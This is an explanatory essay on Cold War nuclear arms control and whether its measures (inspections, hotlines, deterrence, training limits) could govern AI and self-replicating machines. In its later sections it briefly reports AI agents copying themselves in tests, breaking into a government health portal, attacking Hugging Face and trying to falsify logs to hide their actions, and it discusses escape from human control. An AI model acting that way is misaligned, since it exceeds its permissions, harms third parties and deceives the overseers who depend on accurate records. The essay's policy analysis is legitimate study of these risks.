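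Measurement errors make this difficult at large plants. If a plant processes 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and inspectors can measure it to within 1 per cent, the uncertainty is 80 kilograms, or about ten bombs' worth. Seals and cameras are therefore as important as measuring the material.

The IAEA uses the methods that the Acheson-Lilienthal report's consultants thought inadequate, according to Y-12, the American nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee. The consultants' doubts were partly justified. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a secret weapons programme, partly at sites they had visited. Countries can now sign an additional agreement that lets inspectors look beyond the material they have declared. In 1992 the IAEA found discrepancies in North Korea's account of its plutonium, but North Korea still tested a bomb in 2006. The National Academy of Sciences'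 *The Future of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Policy* (1997) concluded that even the best imaginable verification could not give complete confidence that nobody had kept a weapon.

### Treaties to slow the arms race

The Soviet Union and the United States also negotiated limits on their own weapons. The table includes New START, a later treaty in the same series.

| Treaty | Limits | Verification | What happened later |
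|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban (1963) | No nuclear tests in the air, in space or under water | Each side's own sensors | Still in force; tests moved underground |
| SALT I (1972) | No new launchers for long-range missiles | Satellites | Expired in 1977 |
| ABM Treaty (1972) | Two missile defence sites each, later one | Satellites | The United States withdrew in 2002 |
| INF Treaty (1987) | No ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Inspectors on site | Ended in 2019 |
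| New START (2010) | 1,550 deployed warheads each | Inspectors and data exchanges | Expired in 2026 |

The test ban greatly reduced radioactive fallout, but it left out underground tests because the two sides could not agree on how many inspections to allow. SALT I had a larger loophole. It limited launchers but not warheads, and both countries were learning to put several warheads on one missile. A country with 1,000 missiles could go from 1,000 warheads to 10,000 without building another launcher.

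The ABM Treaty, signed at the same time as SALT I, limited defences against missiles. Such defences give the other side a reason to build more weapons. A country that wants 500 warheads to reach their targets needs 1,000 if its rival can stop half.

Under the INF Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union abolished a whole class of missiles, destroying 2,692 of them by 1991. American inspectors were stationed outside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors outside a plant in Utah, for up to 13 years. Inspection succeeded because missiles are large, countable objects and both governments wanted to get rid of them. The treaty ended after the United States accused Russia of deploying a banned missile, which Russia denied.

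The world's stock of nuclear warheads peaked at about 70,300 in 1986, 14 years after SALT I, and had fallen by 83 per cent, to about 12,187, by the beginning of 2026. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) points out that officials often credit arms control agreements for this, although most of the reduction happened in the 1990s. Improved relations after the Cold War ended probably explain much of the fall, but the treaties helped each side to reduce its forces while checking that the other was doing the same.

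### How deterrence works

Behind all these measures was deterrence, the policy of preventing an attack by threatening to retaliate. Suppose a country expects to gain G from a nuclear attack and to lose L if the victim retaliates, which happens with probability p. The attack is not worthwhile if

p × L > G.

If an attacker would lose a thousand times as much from retaliation as it could gain by attacking, even a 0.2 per cent chance of retaliation is enough to deter it. But the victim can retaliate only if some of its weapons survive the first attack, so both superpowers put missiles on submarines, which are hard to find.

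Deterrence depends on a rational opponent, meaning one who can estimate the consequences of an attack and wants to avoid disaster. The opponent doesn't have to be wise or kind. Deterrence could fail against a leader who did not care whether his country survived, or who was sure the victim would not dare to retaliate. It also does not prevent accidents.

A rational leader with false information could be just as dangerous. A leader who wrongly believes enemy missiles are on their way may fire before they arrive, because waiting could mean losing their own weapons. Land-based missiles take about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, and missiles from a nearby submarine can arrive much sooner.

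### Three false alarms

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the American and Canadian air defence command in Colorado, and at other American command centres showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Officers warned missile crews and launched fighter planes, and the president's emergency command plane took off without him. They then checked the satellites and radars directly and found no sign of missiles. The alarm lasted about six minutes. Software that simulated an attack had got into the live warning system. The Air Force later built a separate centre for testing.

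In the early hours of 3 June 1980, screens at Strategic Air Command, which controlled American bombers and land-based missiles, showed two missiles coming from submarines, and then 220. Bomber crews started their engines. But NORAD's sensors detected no attack, and command centres were seeing different numbers, so officers decided it was a false alarm. Another false alarm followed three days later. Engineers traced the fault to a failed computer chip that cost 46 cents. A computer kept sending test messages that reported zero missiles, to show that the line was working, and the chip had turned some of the zeros into twos.

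On 26 September 1983, shortly after midnight, a new Soviet satellite system indicated that the United States had launched a missile, then four more. The officer on duty near Moscow, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, had only minutes to decide what to tell his superiors. Tension was high because a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner three weeks earlier, killing 269 people. Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm. He reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, he did not trust the new system, and ground radar showed nothing. The satellites had registered sunlight reflected from clouds as missile launches.

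It may be an exaggeration to call Petrov the man who saved the world, as people often do. He could not launch anything himself, and his superiors would also have looked for confirmation from radar. But if he had reported an attack, they would have had only minutes to do so, and the report would have come from an officer they trusted.

### Whether the system worked

The American political scientist Kenneth Waltz thought deterrence worked very well. In 1981 he argued that it might even be better if more countries had nuclear weapons, provided the weapons spread slowly. Ordinary wars often start because leaders misjudge their chances of winning, but leaders can see without careful calculation that a nuclear war would be a disaster. Waltz expected this to make even reckless leaders cautious and to give them strong reasons to look after their weapons.

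Scott Sagan of Stanford University replied that governments rely on large organisations to control nuclear weapons, and that the members of these organisations make mistakes, follow routines and hide embarrassing failures. For *The Limits of Safety* (1993), he searched American military records for accidents and found many that the public had never heard about.

One false alarm happened during the Cuban missile crisis. On the night of 25 October 1962, a guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at an intruder climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the wrong alarm, which ordered nuclear-armed fighters to take off. The pilots had been told that there would be no practice alerts, so they thought war had begun. An officer stopped them by driving onto the runway and flashing his headlights.

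Waltz could point out that none of these accidents led to a nuclear explosion, let alone a war. In 1979 and 1980, officers followed procedure, checked the warnings against independent sensors and found each mistake within minutes. This is real evidence of safety, but Sagan also showed that adding safeguards can create new ways to fail. The alarm at Volk Field was meant to protect the base, and the messages that caused the 1980 alarm were sent to check that the warning system was working.

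Sagan's evidence is a good argument against the claim that nuclear organisations are reliable because so much depends on them. It does not show that they were close to starting a war, because several people have to accept a false alarm before anyone launches a missile. Those people provide more protection if they check separate evidence than if they all rely on the same faulty screen.

The Soviet submarine B-59 offers the strongest support for the argument that luck decided some cases. On 27 October 1962, American destroyers near Cuba dropped practice depth charges to make the submarine surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. According to one of the men aboard, the exhausted captain thought war might have started and ordered the crew to prepare the torpedo, but Vasily Arkhipov, a senior officer, helped calm him. Other members of the crew doubted that the captain gave such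 an order. If the story is true, the outcome depended partly on Arkhipov happening to be aboard that submarine rather than one of the three others sent with it.

Arkhipov and Petrov used good judgement, but it was still luck that they were on duty. The system was safe only if an ordinary officer in their place would probably have done the same, and there is no way to know that.

The absence of a nuclear war is also weaker evidence than it appears. Suppose the risk of one had been 1 per cent in every year since the first Soviet test in 1949. The chance of reaching 2026 without a war would be

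0.99^77 ≈ 46 per cent.

If the risk of nuclear war had been 0.1 per cent a year, the chance of having avoided one so far would be 93 per cent. That is only about twice the chance at 1 per cent a year, a risk ten times as high. The record is better evidence against very high risks. At 5 per cent a year, the chance would be less than 2 per cent.

Counting the years of survival can also mislead, because nobody would be here to study the record if a war had killed everyone. This matters less for smaller nuclear wars, which would leave many survivors to count them. The best evidence about the risk therefore comes from accidents and near misses, but governments keep many of the records secret.

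### Nuclear arms control in 2026

New START expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the United States and Russia without binding limits on their nuclear forces for the first time since 1972. The treaty had limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026), inspections had stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed, and President Putin suspended Russia's participation in 2023.

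Putin offered to keep to New START's limits for another year if the United States did the same. President Trump did not take up the offer, because he wanted a new treaty that included China. Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) quotes the American official Thomas DiNanno calling a treaty with only one other nuclear power "simply inappropriate in 2026". He also objected that New START did not cover Russia's shorter-range weapons. The American concern about China is reasonable, because China's arsenal has grown to about 620 warheads and is likely to keep growing. But China has about a sixth as many usable warheads as the United States, which is why it refuses to negotiate limits. Russia wants any wider treaty to include Britain and France.

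The United States and Russia could expand their deployed forces quickly because they keep spare warheads in storage. *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits* (Knox, 2026) estimates that they could add hundreds of weapons within weeks and double their deployed forces within a few years. Each country would also know less about what the other was doing. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) warns that the end of New START has removed a source of official data that outside experts relied on.

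The number of usable warheads was rising before the treaty expired. Kristensen and Korda estimate that military stockpiles grew by about 130 warheads in 2025, to 9,745, and that 2,100 to 2,200 warheads are on high alert. The world total is still falling only because Russia and the United States are dismantling old warheads, and they are doing so more slowly than before.

Some Cold War measures are still in place, including the hotline, the Incidents at Sea Agreement and the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The day after New START expired, the Kremlin said both sides wanted to begin talks soon. In late September its spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said the talks should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*).

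On 19 November Trump, Putin and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen and declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev had agreed on this in 1985, as Croucher (2026) noted in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*. Their statement came two years before the INF Treaty, so such declarations can lead to arms control. This time, the three leaders promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date for it, and they announced no negotiations to limit their weapons, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

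## Whether the nuclear experience applies to self-replicating machines and AI

In Shenzhen, Trump and Xi also talked about AI. The next day Trump announced that the two countries would set up "joint guardrails", though KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details. People who want such an agreement often appeal to the Cold War. Their argument goes roughly like this:

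1. The United States and the Soviet Union distrusted each other, but a nuclear war would have ruined both.
2. They therefore locked up their own weapons and agreed on hotlines, inspections and treaties that did not depend on trust.
3. Machines that copied themselves out of control, or AI that nobody could stop, would also ruin every rival.
4. Today's rivals can therefore protect themselves in similar ways.

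The history supports the first two steps. But the conclusion follows only if the conditions that made the nuclear measures work also hold now. Inspectors could count missiles because missiles are large and take years to build. Governments also had a lot of time to act. The hotline came 18 years after Hiroshima, and the INF Treaty came 42 years after.

### Comparing the cases

| | Nuclear weapons | Self-replicating factories | AI models |
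|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce material | Plutonium or highly enriched uranium | Chips and precision parts, until the factory can make its own | Advanced chips, mainly for training |
| Visibility to inspectors | Good for plants and missiles, poor for warheads | Good for large factories, poor for microscopic machines | Good for large data centres, poor for weights |
| Number of actors | Nine countries | None yet | A few leading companies, but anyone can download an open-weight model |
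| Civilian value | High for reactors, none for warheads | High | High, often for the same model that is dangerous |
| Owners | Governments | Unknown | Mostly companies |
| Speed | Years to build an arsenal, minutes to use it | About a year per copy in NASA's design | Months between models, under an hour per copy in some tests |
| Copies itself | No | Yes | Yes, in tests on prepared targets |
| Acts against its owner | No | Possibly | Sometimes, in tests and accidents |

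Joy contrasted weapons that need rare materials with technologies that need only knowledge. AI has features of both. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips that few companies can make, so a government can find out who is doing it. Unlike a bomb, however, the finished model is a file of weights that anyone who has it can copy, and one of the models that copied itself in the Palisade experiments ran on a single GPU. Controls modelled on nuclear ones are therefore most likely to work before the weights leave the developer's control.

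Civilian uses are also harder to separate from dangerous ones in AI than in nuclear technology. The Non-Proliferation Treaty could offer countries reactors in return for giving up bombs, because a country can use reactors without having bombs. An AI model that finds weaknesses in software can help a hospital repair its computers or help a criminal break into them. Nobody can supply the model's ability to do the first without its ability to do the second, although developers try to do something similar by training models to refuse dangerous requests.

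Treaties bind governments, and governments owned the nuclear weapons. Companies own most of the leading AI models, so a government has to regulate its companies before it can make promises about them to another government. In the United States, the companies' commitments are still voluntary. According to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), the companies that signed the White House accord plan for an independent committee to meet by 31 January 2027 and assess whether they are complying.

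People who want a ban emphasise the last row of the table. Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* argues that a nuclear weapon is a tool, while a superintelligent system would be an agent that could pursue its own objectives. This difference is real, but it could make cooperation easier as well as harder. Governments wanted nuclear weapons because they could control them. No government would gain from a machine it could not control, so rivals have a stronger common interest in preventing one than they had in giving up nuclear weapons. But they will act on that interest only if they believe the danger is real, and each may think its own engineers can keep control.

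### Where the physics is close

A chain reaction and a population of self-replicating machines grow by the same arithmetic. A neutron splits a uranium nucleus, which releases more neutrons that can split more nuclei. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of new splittings that each splitting causes. As with a reproduction number, the reaction grows if k is above 1 and dies out if k is below 1. Over n generations, the reaction changes by a factor of k^n.

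In a bomb, k is about 2 and a generation lasts roughly a hundred-millionth of a second. In less than a millionth of a second, eighty generations split 2^80, or about 1.2 × 10^24, atoms, which is nearly half the atoms in a kilogram of uranium-235.

Enrico Fermi's team ran the first nuclear reactor in Chicago in December 1942 at a neutron multiplication factor (k) of about 1.0006, and its power doubled roughly every two minutes. They could control it by hand because a little under 1 per cent of the neutrons are released seconds after fission, which raises the average time between generations from about a thousandth of a second to nearly a tenth. If all the neutrons had been released at once, the power would have doubled about every second, too fast to control by hand.

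Control depends on how quickly people can respond relative to how quickly the machines can copy themselves. A lunar factory that copies itself once a year leaves people plenty of time, but an AI program that can copy itself in under an hour does not, so other software would have to respond to it.

The comparison also fails because nobody can measure an AI program's reproduction number on the internet without releasing it, and the number would change whenever owners repaired their computers. Fermi's team measured the neutrons as they added each layer of the reactor, so they could tell how close k was to 1 before it got there. An escaped program might also search for more computers to run on, whereas a chain reaction can't spread beyond its fuel. Populations of machines might evolve by inheriting improvements, which neutrons don't do.

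### A Baruch Plan for AI

The most ambitious proposals would revive the idea of international ownership. In *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe studied the debate over atomic energy between 1944 and 1951 and drew lessons from the Baruch Plan, but they didn't recommend copying it. They found that radical schemes for international control can win broad support when a technology threatens everyone's existence, but the support can be weak and cynical. They also thought that secrecy could do harm, that technical experts needed political skill, and that policy would probably look more like muddling through than grand strategy.

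In an AI version of the plan, an international authority would carry out the largest training runs itself, and any run of that size elsewhere would be a violation. This would keep the best feature of the Acheson-Lilienthal report, because inspectors would not need to guess what anyone intended to do with a model. The arrangement would also put a great deal of power in one organisation. If that organisation misused its models or lost control of them, nobody else would have comparable models to respond with.

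An AI freeze would raise the same disagreement as in 1946 over who must give something up first. Chris McGuire, a former official of the US National Security Council, says the United States is ahead in AI but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. The United States would have to give up an advantage, and China would have to stop just before it expected to catch up. The gap is at least narrower than in 1946, when only one country had the bomb, so each side would have less to give up.

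### An inspectorate like the IAEA

A less drastic proposal is to leave AI with the companies and send inspectors. OpenAI's leaders suggested in 2023 that the world would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency for superintelligence. Sam Altman repeated the suggestion in New Delhi on 19 February 2026 and wanted the body to be able to respond quickly to change, according to Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026).

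In *UN Approaching AI From Wrong Side*, Accascina (2026) argues from the point of view of countries without leading AI companies. Britain and the United States already test new models under voluntary agreements, and he asks why the other 191 states should not have the same assurance. IAEA inspections give assurance to countries without nuclear programmes, which could not carry out the inspections themselves. He also thinks AI companies have reason to cooperate, since they already cite outside tests as evidence that they are responsible.

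Vadim Kozyulin of the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy considers an AI counterpart to the IAEA unlikely because the spread of AI is so hard to control, according to Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026). The IAEA's accounting is designed to detect missing material, so a similar system would not detect someone copying a model's weights, which leaves the original in place.

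Inspectors could count chips instead. But if there were 20 million AI chips in the world and inspectors lost track of 1 per cent of them, the 200,000 missing chips would be enough to train a very capable model. Similarly, a small percentage error at a large plutonium plant amounts to enough plutonium for several bombs.

Copying the IAEA would also create a political problem that supporters of an AI inspectorate seldom mention. The IAEA mainly checks countries that have promised not to have nuclear weapons, and the five recognised nuclear powers let it inspect only the civilian sites they choose. An AI agency on the same terms would have the least access in the United States and China, where most of the leading models are. To be useful, it would have to inspect sites in those countries that their governments had not chosen to open, which the IAEA has never done in the nuclear powers.

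### Checking chips and data centres

*What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), by Yonadav Shavit, proposes a way such an agency might check what AI chips are being used for. The chips would occasionally record a fingerprint of the weights they are working on, and inspectors would collect these records from a random sample of chips. The developer would then have to produce a training history that matched the fingerprints, and the inspectors could rerun short stretches of it to check that it was genuine.

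The sample can be surprisingly small. If a forbidden training run uses 1 per cent of a country's declared chips, and inspectors check 300 chips at random, the chance that they pick at least one of those in the run is

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95 per cent.

The calculation holds whether the country has 100,000 chips or ten million. But inspectors can sample only the chips they know about, so they would miss a hidden data centre, as the IAEA missed undeclared sites in Iraq. Sampling also works better for detecting the training of AI models than their use, because a program running on two stolen GPUs would be very unlikely to appear in any sample.

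Mauricio Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) compares this problem with nuclear verification. It concludes that governments could reduce the difficulties to a level that nuclear inspectors have managed, if they prepared. They would need secure ways to check chips without exposing companies' secrets, and a partial system that they could expand quickly once they had the political will. Nuclear inspections took decades to prepare, and most of this work on AI chips has yet to be done.

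American policy may be making the chips harder to count. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese organisations rent in other countries' data centres. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said Chinese companies were ordering few of the Nvidia chips they could still buy because they were trying to develop their own. He thought they were probably many years behind. If they catch up, inspectors will need access to Chinese chip factories as well as to the sales records of American and Taiwanese companies. The United States could still offer to ease the restrictions in return for inspections, but Bessent did not suggest this.

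### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed a form of deterrence in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They argued that a country that got far ahead in AI would threaten its rivals, either by dominating them or by losing control of its own system, so the rivals would sabotage its project before it succeeded. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and thought it already described the great powers' position.

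A rival could begin with spying and covert interference in a training run, then move to open cyberattacks and finally bomb data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang wanted governments to make these steps clear in advance and to build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. Governments that all expected sabotage would have little reason to race.

The weakness of this idea is that the threat is much smaller than in nuclear deterrence. A country that starts a nuclear war may lose its cities, while one that gambles on superintelligence may lose some data centres and a year's work. Suppose it would gain 100 from success and lose 20 if its rival sabotaged the project. If p is the chance that sabotage succeeds, the gamble is not worthwhile when

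(1 − p) × 100 < p × 20,

so p has to exceed five in six, or about 83 per cent. The rival must first notice the project and then stop it. Even if it has a 90 per cent chance of doing each, the overall chance is only 81 per cent. By contrast, the threat of nuclear retaliation can work even if retaliation is very unlikely.

Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney made related objections in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025). They argued that governments have limited insight into each other's progress, that sabotage might not work, and that nobody has defined how much progress would justify an attack. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied that deterrence has never depended on perfectly clear limits. That is true, but ambiguity also gives a frightened government a reason to attack early. A false report of a rival's breakthrough could then have the same effect as the false alarms of 1979 and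 1980, and the government could not use radar to check it.

MAIM also deters only governments, so it might persuade a country not to build a dangerous system but would do nothing about one that had already escaped. Wang, who now runs AI at Meta, seems more worried about that possibility than he was. In an essay on 22 November 2026, he wrote that he found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than people, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

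### Treaties to halt superintelligence

Others want governments to agree not to build such systems. In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that expects superintelligence to kill everyone if anyone builds it soon, published a draft agreement for a coalition led by the United States and China. It would forbid training runs of more than 10^24 calculations, a tenth of the threshold at which the European Union presumes that a model carries systemic risk. Owners would have to submit to monitoring of any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s. The draft would also restrict research that makes AI more capable.

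The figure of 16 is low so that people could not easily get round the limit with small, unmonitored groups of chips. An H100 can do about 10^15 calculations a second at its peak and perhaps 40 per cent of that in practice, so 16 of them would take about five years to reach the limit.

A fixed limit on training computation would soon become too high. Algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled every year. At that rate, in three years a developer could do with about 4 × 10^22 calculations what takes 10^24 today. Regulators would have to keep lowering the limit, which would cover more and more ordinary users, or suppress the research that improves efficiency. Inspectors can count chips, but they would find it much harder to stop researchers from discovering better algorithms. Limits on training would also not affect existing models, some of which can already copy themselves.

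The United States is unlikely to sign. In Shenzhen, Trump called superintelligence "almost completely good" and said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of it. Some members of Congress disagree, including Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat who wants to ban superintelligence. A change of government could therefore change the American position, as it has in nuclear arms control, but other countries would not know how long the new position would last.

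### A hotline for AI accidents

Much less ambitious measures have made some progress. In late September 2026, as Xi visited Washington, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that the two countries had just held their first AI dialogue. The governments then announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) likens the channel to the nuclear hotline and quotes both official texts, which are nearly identical except that the American one refers to "super intelligence" and the Chinese one to AI. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Wu, 2026) reported that the two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces.

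A company would tell its government about a serious incident, the government would decide whether it was serious enough to share, and officials would then use the channel to alert the other country. Paul Triolo, a consultant interviewed by VOA, said both countries would first need laws requiring companies to report incidents, and would then have to agree on a threshold. He thought a likely trigger was an AI agent getting into websites in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a higher threshold, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital.

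The threshold matters because AI agents have already acted across borders. Australia says that an OpenAI agent broke into a government portal for health data. If the same thing had happened in China, Triolo's threshold would have required a call to Beijing, but Chan's might not have. A low threshold could produce so many alerts that officials stopped taking them seriously, while a high one would leave them with little practice before a real crisis.

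An alert also has to be believable. When Johnson told Moscow in 1967 that American planes were only going to help the *Liberty*, the Soviet navy could watch where they went. If an American AI agent attacked a Chinese power grid, Washington might truthfully say that nobody had ordered it, but a government that had ordered the attack would say the same. The AI company's records could settle the question if both sides trusted them. But sharing them would reveal how the system worked, and the agent might have falsified them, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to do with logs to hide their actions.

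The other limit is speed, because OpenAI could not have warned anybody until it discovered that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. A foreign victim could still have used the channel to ask Washington whether an American company was responsible.

On 10 November, Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

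After Shenzhen, Bessent announced a further understanding that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. Xi and President Biden had agreed in November 2024 that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, so this would extend the principle to other weapons. But VOA found no mention of it in the written statements released after the talks. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* reports that China's account called for AI to remain under human control but listed no military limits. The article also asks whether a commander would have to approve every strike or only the operation as a whole.

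The value of the understanding depends on the answer to that question. A commander who approves an operation in the morning and lets software choose 500 targets in the afternoon has been involved, but has not decided on each target. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Even with satellites and inspectors, it would be hard to tell whether a person or a program had chosen a target.

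### Objections to the comparison

Some researchers think that comparing AI with nuclear weapons is dangerous. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talk of a race could make governments cut corners on safety and treat one another as enemies, even if no race had existed before. In the late 1950s, for example, many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and Kennedy campaigned on this "missile gap". Satellites later showed that the Soviet Union had only a handful, but by then the United States had already started building many more of its own.

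This objection is persuasive about the word "race", but less so about the comparison as a whole. Bessent says the best defence against dangerous Chinese models is for American companies to keep their lead, and he would probably think so even if nobody had ever compared AI to nuclear weapons. People who cite the hotline and the INF Treaty use the comparison to argue for cooperation.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University argue that trying to keep powerful AI in a few hands, as governments did with nuclear weapons, would concentrate power and leave society more fragile if those few failed. They would rather strengthen the likely targets of AI attacks, such as computer networks. This advice suits open-weight models, which nobody can recall once they are released, but it works less well if attackers can improve faster than hospitals can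 update their software.

Other industries may provide better models for handling everyday accidents. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report their mistakes confidentially to NASA, and doing so gives them some protection from penalties. NASA runs the system because pilots did not trust the regulator that could punish them. Sagan found that nuclear organisations hid embarrassing accidents, and AI companies have similar reasons to hide theirs.

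*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and colleagues, drew on aviation and finance to propose that an international organisation certify countries whose rules for AI companies meet a common standard. Certified countries would refuse to sell chips to the others or buy their AI products. The United States already uses a version of this in aviation, preventing airlines from adding flights to American airports if their home country fails a safety review. The arrangement deals with private ownership better than nuclear treaties do, because each government regulates its own companies. But it depends on exclusion harming the excluded country, and few countries could exclude the United States or China without serious harm to themselves.

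Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, hopes to model an AI "pact" on the response to the 2008 financial crisis. He wants the G20 countries to agree on it at their summit in Manchester in November 2027, according to Enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*. But the leaders who tightened financial rules after 2008 had just watched banks collapse, while Burnham is asking for agreement before a comparable disaster.

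Biology is the closest match for anything that copies itself. Public health officials look for outbreaks, isolate the infected and make others harder to infect, rather than trying to count every virus. These measures all lower the reproduction number. But biology has weaker treaties than the nuclear field, and the Soviet biological weapons programme showed how little a ban without inspections can achieve. A sensible arrangement for AI might therefore use nuclear-style controls for large data centres and public health methods for anything that gets out of them.

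### Measure by measure

| Cold War measure | What transfers | What does not |
|---|---|---|
| Coded locks | Keeping the weights on guarded servers, where the owner can refuse to run them | A lock cannot disable a copy that someone else runs |
| Two-person rules | Two employees must approve moving the weights or removing a safeguard | People cannot carefully approve thousands of actions an hour |
| Hotline | A quick warning that an incident was an accident | The other side may have no way to check |
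| Incidents at Sea Agreement | Rules of conduct and regular private meetings | Ships are easy to identify and AI agents are not |
| IAEA accounting | Counting chips and visiting large data centres | Counting weights |
| Limits on weapons | Limits on the size of training runs | The limits weaken as training becomes more efficient |
| Deterrence | Threats against a government that takes reckless risks | Threats against a machine, or against people nobody can identify |
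| Checking alarms against other sensors | Independent evidence before anyone retaliates for an AI attack | Minutes of warning time, if the attack is faster than a missile |

The locks and two-person rules are the easiest to adopt, because a company or country benefits from them even if its rivals do nothing. Kennedy did not need Soviet consent to lock American weapons. Limits on training are the hardest, because either side would be at a disadvantage if it followed them and its rival did not.

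The nuclear measures would work well for self-replicating factories as long as the factories needed imported parts. Inspectors could count shipments of chips to the Moon more easily than they count plutonium. Once a factory could make all its own parts, inspectors would have to find and count the factories, which could double in number between annual inspections.

The Incidents at Sea Agreement deserves more attention than it gets in proposals for AI. It dealt with small collisions between American and Soviet ships that might have escalated into a larger conflict. The United States and China could similarly agree not to test AI agents against each other's hospitals or power grids, and have engineers meet twice a year to review complaints. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that the two governments need a habit of talking before a crisis comes, and naval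 officers acquired that habit by discussing minor collisions. But a captain could usually tell whose ship had hit his. Engineers would need to know whose agent had caused an incident, so developers would first have to make their agents identify themselves on other people's networks, and an agent that had escaped might not do so.
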